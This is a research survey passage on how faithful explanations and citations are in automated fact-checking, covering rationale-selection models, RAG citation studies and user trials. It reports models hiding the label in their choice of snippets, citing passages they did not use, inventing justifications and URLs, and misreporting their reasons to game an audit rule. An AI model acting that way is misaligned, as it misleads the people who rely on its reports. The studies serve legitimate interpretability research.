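For the beers' appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model that selected about as much text. This measures whether the words are on topic, not whether they justify the rating. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) reprints benchmark results in which the design did much worse on FEVER. When trained without marked evidence, it had a macro-F1 of 71.8, and its selections did not match the marked evidence at all.

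### Judging the claim from each sentence separately

Glockner and colleagues avoid random selection by having the model judge the claim from every sentence in turn:

1. Pair the claim with each sentence of the document. Add one candidate that has the claim but no sentence.
2. Run BERT on each candidate separately to get a score for each label.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and compute the candidate's loss lᵢ, which is −ln(probability of the correct label).
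4. Take the candidate's highest label score as its confidence cᵢ.
5. Turn the confidences into weights wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ). A higher τ spreads the weight more evenly.
6. Change the parameters to reduce the weighted loss Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ.

For a new claim, the model displays the candidate with the highest confidence and outputs that candidate's label.

One FEVER claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages, and the correct label is "supported". The table uses invented scores and τ = 1.

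| Candidate | Score for "supported" | Score for "refuted" | Confidence | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crawford married four times." | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Sentence about her withdrawal from public life | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Claim only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The weighted loss is 0.22. If the "refuted" score of the second sentence were 3 instead of 1, its weight would rise to 0.49 and the weighted loss to 1.53. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence in sentences that lead to wrong answers, even though no one has marked the right sentence. The weights must add up to 1 because otherwise the model could reduce the loss without limit by giving every candidate a very negative confidence.

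Glockner and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The version of FEVER they used contains claims that a given Wikipedia article supports or refutes. In MultiRC, the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a text is correct, and the marked evidence always has at least two sentences. Movies contains positive and negative film reviews. The pipeline in the table has a separate selector and predictor, and its developers trained the selector on marked evidence.

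| Model | FEVER accuracy | MultiRC accuracy | Movies accuracy | FEVER: correct label and complete marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with full text | 90.2% | 67.7% | 90.1% | – |
| Pipeline | 87.8% | 65.0% | 86.0% | 78.1% |
| Sentence by sentence, no marked evidence | 90.1% | 66.8% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Sentence by sentence, with marked evidence | 90.7% | 69.1% | 85.8% | 83.9% |

On FEVER, the restriction barely reduced accuracy. The MultiRC result is suspiciously good, since one sentence should not be enough to answer its questions. Glockner and colleagues found that the full-text model had an F1 of 93.3 on questions that three single-sentence models all answered correctly, but 11.8 on questions that none of them answered correctly. High accuracy on MultiRC is therefore weak evidence that a model combines sentences.

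The method failed on Movies because reviews usually contain both praise and criticism. Training penalizes the model for classifying a positive sentence as positive if the review as a whole is negative. FEVER articles rarely have evidence for both sides, but news reports about a rumour often do. The Movies result may therefore be a better indication than the FEVER result of how the method would perform on a story like the one about Robert Plant.

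### Controlling how much the selector keeps

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, let the selector keep several sentences, which the predictor reads together. The information bottleneck is the principle of keeping as little of the input as possible while retaining what predicts the label. In their version, the developer chooses a target share π of sentences to keep. If θⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence j, the loss is

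prediction loss + β × Σⱼ [θⱼ ln(θⱼ/π) + (1 − θⱼ) ln((1 − θⱼ)/(1 − π))].

The sum measures how far the selector's probabilities are from the target. With π = 0.2, a sentence with θ = 0.2 adds nothing, one with θ = 0.01 adds 0.18, and one with θ = 0.9 adds 1.15. With β = 1, the value the researchers used, raising a sentence's θ from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces the total loss only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than 1.15. During training, a number between 0 and 1 replaces each keep-or-drop decision, so the loss changes smoothly. Paranjape and colleagues had found that training with randomly drawn selections was unstable.

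On FEVER, the model had an F1 of 84.7 when it kept 20% of the sentences, compared with 89.5 for BERT with the full text. Methods that only penalize the number of kept sentences scored about 83. Adding marked evidence for a quarter of the training examples raised the model's F1 to 88.8 and its match with human marks from 45.5 to 66.6.

### Computing the verdict from written steps

ProoFVer applies the restriction to a chain of logical steps. Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021), in *ProoFVer*, trained a language model to split a claim into parts, copy a matching piece of evidence for each part, and name the logical relation between the two. These examples come from different claims:

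| Part of the claim | Evidence | Relation | Verdict if it was "supported" before |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is a soccer team" | "is a professional association football club" | evidence is more specific | supported |
| "feeds" | "attracting" | unrelated | not enough information |
| "short story" | "novel" | cannot both be true | refuted |

A fixed set of rules then computes the verdict from the written relations alone, without using the text. The verdict starts at "supported" and moves between the three options according to each relation in turn.

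ProoFVer labeled 79.3% of FEVER test claims correctly, compared with 76.0% for the best rival using the same retrieved sentences. Fifteen participants also predicted its verdicts more accurately when shown its steps (82% correct) than when shown only the retrieved evidence (69%). Some of this gain may come from having less to read, because the steps were shown with only the evidence sentences they used, while the evidence-only condition included all five retrieved sentences.

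The rules can also turn reasonable-looking steps into a wrong verdict. For the claim that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, ProoFVer wrote one negation for "neither" and another for "nor". The two cancelled out, so ProoFVer labeled the false claim as supported. A reader who knows the rules can find this error in the steps, which is an advantage over a list of snippets.

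### The predictor still sees the claim

A predictor must read a claim to check it, so hiding the unselected parts of the document does not stop it from using shortcuts in the claim itself, such as the words "did not".

Glockner and colleagues partly address this problem by including the claim alone as a candidate. A model that needs no evidence can select it, so the reader sees an empty explanation instead of an irrelevant sentence. Their model rarely selected it. But every other candidate also includes the claim, so a selected sentence may not have affected the verdict. On the balanced pairs of Schuster and colleagues, where the claim's wording gives no clue, the model's macro-F1 was 65.1 without marked evidence, compared with 64.5 for full-text BERT, so restricting the model to selected sentences had barely reduced its dependence on shortcuts.

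ProoFVer reached 81.7% accuracy on such pairs without extra training, 13 points higher than the next best system in its comparison. This may be because it has to match each part of the claim with evidence. For the other designs, a developer still has to swap the selected snippet and check whether the verdict changes.

### The selection can signal the label

A selector that reads the whole document can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of snippets. For example, it could select the first sentence whenever the claim is supported and the second whenever it is refuted. The predictor would then learn to use the sentence's position instead of its words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a similar code for sentiment, in which the selector picks one word for "positive" and two for "negative".

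*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that joint training can produce such codes. One model recognized handwritten digits with 96% accuracy although its predictor received only one selected pixel per image. A single pixel contains far too little information to identify a digit, but its position can encode the digit the selector recognized. The paper also proved that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best solution under a penalty on length selects at most one feature. With two labels and a ten-sentence article, one sentence would be enough, regardless of its content.

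Text models show signs of this too. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trained a classifier to guess models' predictions from only the positions of the selected words. For news topics, where chance is 25%, it was right 41% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 35% for a design that trains the selector and predictor separately. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the positions. Position may also be related to the label for ordinary reasons, such as where writers put their conclusions.

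Glockner and colleagues' method largely rules out this kind of code. Their model scores each sentence without seeing its position or the rest of the document, so no component can infer the answer from other text and signal it through the selection. Paranjape and colleagues' selector, however, reads the whole document.

For jointly trained models, Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. Because the hiding is random, which features are hidden gives no clue to the label, and the evaluator has to learn from the content. If it cannot predict the label from what the selector picked, the original predictor was probably relying on a code, in which the choice of features itself signals the label. However, the check can miss such codes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023)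 built ten-word explanations of film reviews using nothing from the model except its predicted label, and they scored 83.7% on EVAL-X's accuracy measure and went undetected.

Training on evidence marked by people also helps, according to *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024), because it rewards the selector for matching human choices as well as for helping the predictor. But it can also lead the model to select sentences it does not need. Glockner and colleagues used marked evidence from MultiRC to train a version that could select two sentences. It often chose the same sentence as the version trained without marked evidence, then added a second. In 97% of these cases where it judged the answer correct, the shared sentence alone gave the same result.

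### Nothing explains why the selector chose the passage

A selector's choice can depend on words it leaves out of the snippet, even if it uses no code. Jacovi and Goldberg give the invented example of a film review that mentions Iran and says the writer was "disappointed" that the film was so short. The selector decides on "negative" because of the word "Iran", then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor does depend on "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would change the outcome.

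In a related result, Jethani and colleagues prove that if a feature only determines which other features matter, the best solution leaves it out of the selection. In fact-checking, a notice that an article is satire could be such a feature. The notice could change which sentences the selector chooses without being shown to the reader.

ProoFVer has the same gap at an earlier step. The rules show how the relations produce the verdict, but a neural network chose the relations after reading the claim and all the evidence. Krishna and colleagues also generated the steps it was trained on automatically, and discarded sequences that did not lead to the known label. The network may therefore have learned to write steps that fit a likely verdict.

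Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model predicts from the full text, a selector then looks for a passage, and the system checks that the passage alone gives the same prediction. This cannot reduce accuracy, and it accurately presents the passage as support for a decision already made. But it no longer guarantees that nothing else in the document mattered. The check is also the sufficiency half of an erasure test, so like that test, it fails to detect models that decide from the claim's wording.

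### Claims that need several sentences

Judging each sentence separately works badly when the evidence is spread across several sentences. A ten-sentence article has 10 single sentences, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and running BERT on every combination soon takes too much memory. Glockner and colleagues instead combined the vectors of separately encoded sentences. Without marked evidence, this version selected two sentences in at most 1.3% of cases. With marked evidence on MultiRC, it gave the correct answer and selected a complete set of evidence for only 7.1% of examples.

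Designs that let the predictor read several sentences together avoid this problem. ProoFVer correctly labeled 67.5% of the FEVER claims that need more than one sentence, compared with 60.1% for a version that processed one sentence at a time and took a majority vote. The FEVER data that Glockner and colleagues used hardly test the ability to combine sentences, since 98.7% of the training claims need only one.

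Even a single sentence may be unclear without its neighbours, for instance if they show who "he" is. Glockner and colleagues recommend always displaying the selected evidence in context. The reader then sees text that the predictor did not receive, so the display should mark exactly which words it did receive.

### What remains of the approach in 2025 and 2026

Many current systems still restrict the model's input through retrieval. In the system by Pavlíček and colleagues, for example, the language model receives at most eight passages. Readers can rule out the influence of other retrieved text only if the system displays every passage the model received. If it displays two of eight, the other six may also have influenced the verdict.

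The guarantee is also weaker for large language models, since they can still use what they remember from training when a document is hidden. *FaithRL* (2026), a method for training models to reason from evidence, prompts the model to answer from either the references or its own knowledge. A second model judges whether the evidence supports each reasoning step. A high score means that the steps agree with the evidence, but the answer may still have come from memory.

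ProoFVer's idea of computing the answer from written steps is also still in use. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which a model writes short programs and a computer runs them, so the result depends on the program. A model that writes an ordinary explanation may instead recall that 7 × 8 = 56 and invent a derivation afterwards. As with ProoFVer, running the program does not explain why the model wrote it.

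Training explanations to agree with an automatic checker is a weaker substitute for making a model decide only from the snippets it selects. Ananthula and Kumarappan reached 98.6% agreement in a programming task, but the explanations described unrelated algorithms.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses "faithful by construction" for a different kind of guarantee. Its system checks an explanation of a game-playing model by changing the situation and running the model again, for example to see whether giving the model a diamond's location would change its plan. An automated fact-checker could do the equivalent by changing the displayed evidence and showing the reader the new verdict.

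## Quotations and citations given by language models

A select-then-predict model can display exactly the passages that reached its predictor, but a large language model that writes a verdict usually generates its citations as part of the text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the common arrangement, a search program finds passages, numbers them and puts them in the prompt with the claim. The model then writes something like "The claim is false. Plant's publicist denied the report [2]." It produces the "[2]" as it does the words before it, by predicting what comes next, so passage 2 need not have influenced the sentence.

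### Where the citation comes from

Citations reach the reader in three ways:

- The model writes them with the answer, as in the example above.
- A separate matching step attaches them afterwards, by searching for a passage that fits each finished sentence.
- A program computes them by removing passages, measuring how much less probable the sentence becomes, and citing the passages that made the most difference.

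In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue that citations added after the answer is written are unfaithful by design, because the matching step has no information about how the model reached its answer. Citations written with the answer may be faithful, but nothing guarantees it. Only computed citations directly measure a source's influence on the answer, and they require running the model many more times.

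### Real, supporting and relied on

Suppose passage 2 contains the publicist's denial, which ends with the words "he rejected a £500m Led Zeppelin reunion". The table shows that a citation to this passage can have some of three properties and lack others.

| What happens | Quotation is real | Passage supports the sentence | Model relied on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the denial, reports it and quotes it accurately | yes | yes | yes |
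| It does the same but changes the words inside the quotation marks | no | yes | yes |
| It misreads the denial and writes that the publicist confirmed the story, quoting the last few words | yes | no | yes |
| It remembers the denial from training and cites passage 2 because it fits | yes | yes | no |

A program can check whether a quotation is real by searching for it in the source. Checking whether the passage supports the claim requires reading it, and checking whether the model relied on the passage requires changing it and running the model again. A reader who clicks on the citation can't tell a quotation that is merely real from one the model relied on.

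The cited page may not even exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial systems were fabricated. The paper notes that tests of whether a page supports the sentence citing it usually assume that the page exists. If 10% of links are fabricated and 90% of the real pages support their sentences, only 81% of all citations lead to a real page that supports the sentence (0.9 × 0.9).

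The same paper reports results for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. On one benchmark, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, with different scoring, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separately scored whether links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant to the topic, and factual accuracy. As the agents searched more deeply, factual accuracy consistently fell while the other two scores stayed stable. Working links to relevant pages are therefore weak evidence that those pages support the text.

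### Hiding a citation and asking people to restore it

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested support with a method they call citation masking and recovery:

1. A language model receives a claim, its correct verdict and several numbered passages, and writes an explanation with citations.
2. The researchers pick one passage and delete the citations to it.
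3. An annotator reads the passage and the whole explanation, and marks every sentence that should cite the passage.
4. The researchers compare these sentences with those that originally cited it.

One claim is that Facebook will donate a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy. One sentence of the explanation cites passage 9, which states that Facebook does not make donations based on shares. If the annotator marks that sentence and one other, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The annotator can understand sentences such as "Such posts are typically part of a long-running scam" because the full explanation is shown.

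Xing and colleagues used 100 claims, with five annotators per claim and one hidden passage in each explanation. They also had GPT-4 do the recovery task for every passage, and counted the explanations in which every citation had an F1 of at least 0.6.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Who chose the evidence | F1 with human annotators | All citations pass, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | people | 0.63 | 31% |
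| GPT-4 | the model | 0.74 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | people | 0.52 | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | the model | 0.53 | 5% |
| LLaMA2 | people | 0.49 | 17% |
| LLaMA2 | the model | 0.49 | 4% |

Of the automatic annotators, GPT-4 also agreed most with the human ones (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65). Five other language models scored 0.51 to 0.59. Two entailment models scored 0.34 and 0.29, probably because they judged each sentence out of context. These figures may be somewhat high because Xing and colleagues merged all wrong choices into one label before calculating them, so two annotators who picked different wrong sentences counted as agreeing.

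The paper concludes that evidence chosen by people leads to better citations, but its human annotators recovered GPT-4's citations more accurately when GPT-4 had chosen the evidence. When GPT-4 annotated the same sample, it was more accurate with evidence chosen by people (0.69 compared with 0.62). The fall from 31% to 9% is also partly due to the number of passages, since people chose about three per claim and GPT-4 about five. If each citation passed independently with a probability of 0.7, all three would pass 34% of the time and all five 17%.

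When two passages state the same fact, the model can cite one while an annotator reasonably chooses the other, and the score counts this as an error. An F1 of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the citations are wrong. The test also can't show whether the evidence led to the verdict, because the model received the verdict in advance.

### Citing a passage the model did not use

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also causally affected the statement. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One retrieved passage states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first passage and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may already have the answer from training and look for a passage that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues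 call post-rationalization. It may then cite the same passage, in which case the output is identical but the citation is unfaithful. A model that only matches words might even cite the passage about nightlife.

By this definition, a passage that the model misread can't be a faithful citation, because it doesn't support the statement. Jacovi and Goldberg's broader definition allows faithful explanations of mistakes, so it is more useful to an editor who wants to know where an error came from.

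To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words), and added it to a different passage. Then they asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model now cited the altered passage for

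- 12% when the passage was a random one
- 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before
- 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with no planted text, which changes how to read the 55%. When the model had already cited a passage for another sentence, it cited the altered version somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without planted text the figure was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited, so the high rate came from the selection and not from the planted words.

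For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt and the model gives its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan found a real effect on these passages. The citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%) on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. These rates are hard to compare with the 57% for Command R+, because the studies differ in the model, the length of the planted phrase and which answers they count.

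In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

This shows that the citation depended on the wording, but the answer could still have come from the Ledger article both times. Khan and Bhuyan measured how often planted words can move a citation, so their conclusion that about one citation in seven is unfaithful goes beyond their evidence.

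They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it might have missed a smaller effect of the training.

### Changing a fact in the evidence

A more direct test is to change a fact in the retrieved passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took answers containing a fact, such as a date, that also appeared in the passages. They replaced that fact with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model used the passages if it now gives the false date, and its memory if it repeats the original one.

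| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.8 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 | 15.7% |

In the four largest of the six models tested, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which examines the internals of Llama 3.1, offers a possible reason. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary of its findings, the model produces citations by shallow rules that run in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

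The percentages depend on how implausible the false date is. For the 7.6-billion-parameter model, the share from memory was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. An absurd date apparently makes the model more likely to answer from memory, so the results for small changes are probably a better guide to ordinary use. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both dates and said the source seemed wrong, which is arguably the best response for a fact-checker.

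Abbas and colleagues tried to use an entailment model to identify answers that came from memory, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to language models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That can't explain the failure, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted the answer. A careful reader would have noticed the changed number, but the entailment model missed it. In ordinary use, when the memory and the passage agree, even a perfect support check could not tell which one the language model used.

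### ContextCite: citations from random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish corroborative citations, which point to text that supports a statement, from contributive citations, which point to text that caused the model to write it. Their method computes contributive citations:

1. Divide the evidence into sources, such as sentences or passages.
2. Remove a random subset, with each source equally likely to stay or go.
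3. Compute the probability p that the model would write the original statement from what is left.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p must lie between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat this many times, and fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds by adding up one weight for each source that stayed, plus a constant.
6. Use the weights as the sources' scores.

Suppose a model labels the Plant claim false after receiving the publicist's denial (A), Branson's denial (B) and the Mirror's story (C). Three passages have only eight subsets, so a program can try them all. The probabilities are invented.

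| Passages kept | Probability of "false" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 0.88 | 2 |
| B | 0.73 | 1 |
| C | 0.27 | −1 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.73 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.88 | 2 |

With A, the average log-odds are (2 + 3 + 1 + 2)/4 = 2. Without A, they are (0 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0, so A has a weight of 2. The same calculation gives B a weight of 1 and C −1. The system would cite the publicist first and Branson second, and could also tell the reader that the Mirror's story counted against the verdict. The effects add up when measured in log-odds. Adding A to nothing raises the probability by 0.38 and adding A to B raises it by only 0.22, but both raise the log-odds by 2.

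Random removal also helps with redundant evidence, which a simple erasure test underrates. Suppose the log-odds are −2 with neither denial, 2 with either one and 2.2 with both. Removing one denial from the full set lowers them by only 0.2, so each looks unimportant. The linear model is also fitted to cases where the other denial is missing, in which the effect is 4, so it credits each denial with the average, 2.1. The fit is no longer exact, since it predicts log-odds of 3.15 with both denials instead of 2.2.

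Long documents have too many subsets of sentences to try them all. In one of the paper's examples, the evidence has 98 sentences and the program makes only 32 random removals, which is too few to determine 98 weights by ordinary fitting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

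In tests on two small language models, Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini, and three datasets, ContextCite's scores predicted the effect of removing text at least as well as attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one source at a time. ContextCite learns to predict this effect. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama 3 but poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also ranked a planted instruction, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore everything else, as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A fact-checker that reads web pages could use these rankings to find a page whose instructions had determined its verdict.

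Removing sources one at a time takes a lot of computation, mainly because the model must run again for each removal. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces this computation, partly by using a smaller model in place of the original, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to predict the effects of removal from attention weights. Both methods are faster but somewhat less accurate.

ContextCite's weights also depend on which statement is being explained, because the method computes the probability of a sentence given everything the model wrote before it. If an answer begins "The publicist denied the report" and ends "so the claim is false", the ending stays probable when the passages are removed because the opening is still there. The weights for the ending may then be close to zero even though the passages decided the verdict.

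Low weights can also mean that the model could have answered from memory anyway. Abbas and colleagues tested whether removing passages one at a time could distinguish answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. The method scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best method compared the probability of the disputed word with and without all the passages, and it averaged 0.79. They conclude that even this method measures whether the model could answer from memory, not whether it used the passages, and that it is too inaccurate for flagging individual citations.

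### Stored knowledge and retrieved evidence in fact-checking

The studies by Wallat, Khan and Abbas and their colleagues used ordinary questions. For fact-checking, Bakke and Heggelund compared the verdicts that Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gave on 500 AVeriTeC claims with and without retrieved evidence:

| Verdict | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 | 142 |
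| Refuted | 133 | 334 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 |

The full system was not just repeating what the model would have answered from memory, since the two verdicts matched for only 31% of claims. When the model answered "refuted" from memory, the full system agreed 81% of the time, but the system gave that verdict to 67% of all claims. When the model answered "supported", the reported percentages imply that the system agreed on about 38 of 99 claims.

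Stored knowledge can also affect the verdict before the model reads any evidence. Bakke and Heggelund found that the model sometimes refused to write a supporting document for the search if it treated the claim as false, which biases the search towards refuting evidence. A reader who sees only the citations cannot detect this bias.

*Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o without evidence as a baseline for a system that searches congressional voting records and economic statistics. GPT-4o had to choose one of five verdicts, from "false" to "true".

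| Condition | 79 claims about votes | 68 claims about statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| Retrieved evidence, all claims | 7.6% | 21.4% |
| Retrieved evidence, only claims where it was relevant | 20.7% | 42.9% |

Devasier and colleagues conclude that the model's own knowledge is insufficient, but lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score of 4.4%, because picking one of five verdicts at random would be right 20% of the time. The model may have declined to answer or strongly favored the wrong labels. The last row also covers fewer claims than the others, and those claims may be easier. The increase from 7.3% to 21.4% on claims about statistics is better evidence that retrieval helped.

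How well a model can judge claims from memory depends on the claims. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) had the small model Phi-4-mini judge claims from nine datasets. On one set of automatically generated statements, it scored 96 out of a possible 100 without retrieval and 95 with it. On AVeriTeC, retrieval raised the score from 53 to 72. Citations for well-known facts are thus the most likely to have no effect on the model's verdict, since it can judge those facts correctly without evidence.

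*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a design suited to separating the influence of evidence from that of the model's internal knowledge. The model first judges a claim without evidence, then receives realistic fabricated evidence for the opposite verdict. But the second prompt includes an instruction to use both the information provided and internal knowledge, so a model that keeps its first verdict is still following instructions. Researchers testing reliance on evidence should tell the model which source takes priority.

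### Reasons that do not explain the verdict

The rationales that language models often write along with their citations can be just as misleading about the cause of the verdict. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied LLaDA, a model that can fill in missing text in any order. The researchers fixed a wrong verdict and had the model fill in the justification. In 37% of cases the model used faulty logic to support the wrong verdict, and in 13% it invented facts that were not in the evidence.

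When LLaDA was given one of these corrupted justifications and had to fill in the verdict, the justification also strongly influenced the verdict. In normal use, the model settles on a verdict early, writes reasons for it and then takes those reasons into account, so a rationale written to defend the early verdict can still affect the final answer.

*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) examined models that detect misinformation and found that nearly half of the rationales from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, consisted entirely of unnecessary steps. Extra checks can also cause errors, because the model tends to answer "fake" if any check fails. If each of ten independent checks wrongly failed 5% of the time, a true story would fail at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

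Irrelevant information can change the reasons a model gives without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare summaries and changed the labels showing who had written them. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed substantially, and in two models they often moved towards the label. Some rewording is likely after any change to a prompt, so the size of the change alone proves little.

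Labels affected the verdicts less when the model had to write notes with quotations first and then judge from those notes alone. After seeing that the labels were wrong, models changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts under this procedure, compared with 76% to 85% under the ordinary one. A fact-checker could also collect its quotations before giving a verdict, although Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries.

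Rationales can also mislead other models. In Zhang and Wu's (2026) *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, one model answered a question and a second checked whether the evidence supported the answer. They put factual errors into the rationale but kept the evidence and answer the same. When the prompt told the checker to examine the rationale, its judgment changed in 34% to 55% of cases. Without that instruction, the errors changed its judgment in 10% to 22% of cases, and harmless rewording changed it in at most 2.5%.

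Rejecting an answer with a faulty rationale can be reasonable, but a single "supported" label doesn't show why the answer was rejected. When Zhang and Wu asked about the answer and the rationale separately, the checker accepted the answer in 84% to 90% of the corrupted cases but the rationale in only 11% to 12%. In a check of 100 unaltered rationales, 11 were also unfaithful to the evidence.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, reading a language model's explanation helps predict what the model will do in other cases. However, about 15% of explanations from two small models and about 7% of those from leading models led every predictor to the wrong answer.

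A developer checking a model's account of its reasons also has to choose which parts of the input to test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that if auditors test mainly the factors a model reports as important, a model rewarded for accurate reports can earn more reward by reporting that nothing mattered. They propose also testing some factors chosen regardless of the report. In fact-checking, this means removing or altering some passages the model did not cite, which is also the only way to discover that one of them decided the verdict.

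## Usefulness: whether snippets help people judge claims

A snippet is useful if people judge claims better with it than without it. Judging well includes rejecting the model's verdict when it is wrong, so a trial has to include wrong verdicts. If people judge 70% of claims correctly on their own and a model judges 80% correctly, a snippet that persuaded everyone to accept every verdict would raise their accuracy to 80% without helping anyone catch the model's mistakes.

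Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, look for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Over-reliance usually means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, but Fok and Weld argue that this can be reasonable. Someone who is right 60% of the time should normally follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though the AI will occasionally be wrong.

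### Better ratings without better judgments

Ratings of trust, satisfaction and adequacy are easier to collect than measurements of how accurately people judge claims, but the ratings can rise while accuracy stays the same. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt et al., 2024) measured both. In the study, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged eight news items with a simulated AI, which rated each item's truthfulness and was wrong about two. One group saw only the rating. A second group also saw a readability score and highlighted passages, and a third saw a written explanation.

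| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 75% | – |
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

Crowdworkers using the AI did better than either the crowdworkers or the AI alone. But the 82% includes crowdworkers who saw only the rating, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations. The journalists rated both kinds of explanation as significantly more useful than the rating alone, but their accuracy barely changed whichever version they used.

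The paper concludes that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. The evidence is weak because only ten journalists saw the written explanations. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant with them (p = 0.32), but neither was the difference without explanations (p = 0.06), when there were eight journalists. On the two items the AI labeled wrongly, both groups followed it less often than on the others, and the journalists followed it much less often than the crowdworkers did.

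*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the same experiment. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, says the later paper incorporates the earlier data, so the two are not independent evidence. The 2025 paper reports that accuracy varied more among people who saw written explanations, and warns that explanations can cause overconfidence. About 20% of the crowdworkers who saw only the rating asked for more information on how the AI had reached it, compared with 10% of those who saw highlights and 8% of those who saw written explanations.

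The explanations were highlights and written text rather than evidence snippets. The highlights marked emotional language and claims worth checking in the news item itself. Human experts wrote the text to simulate the output of an ideal system.

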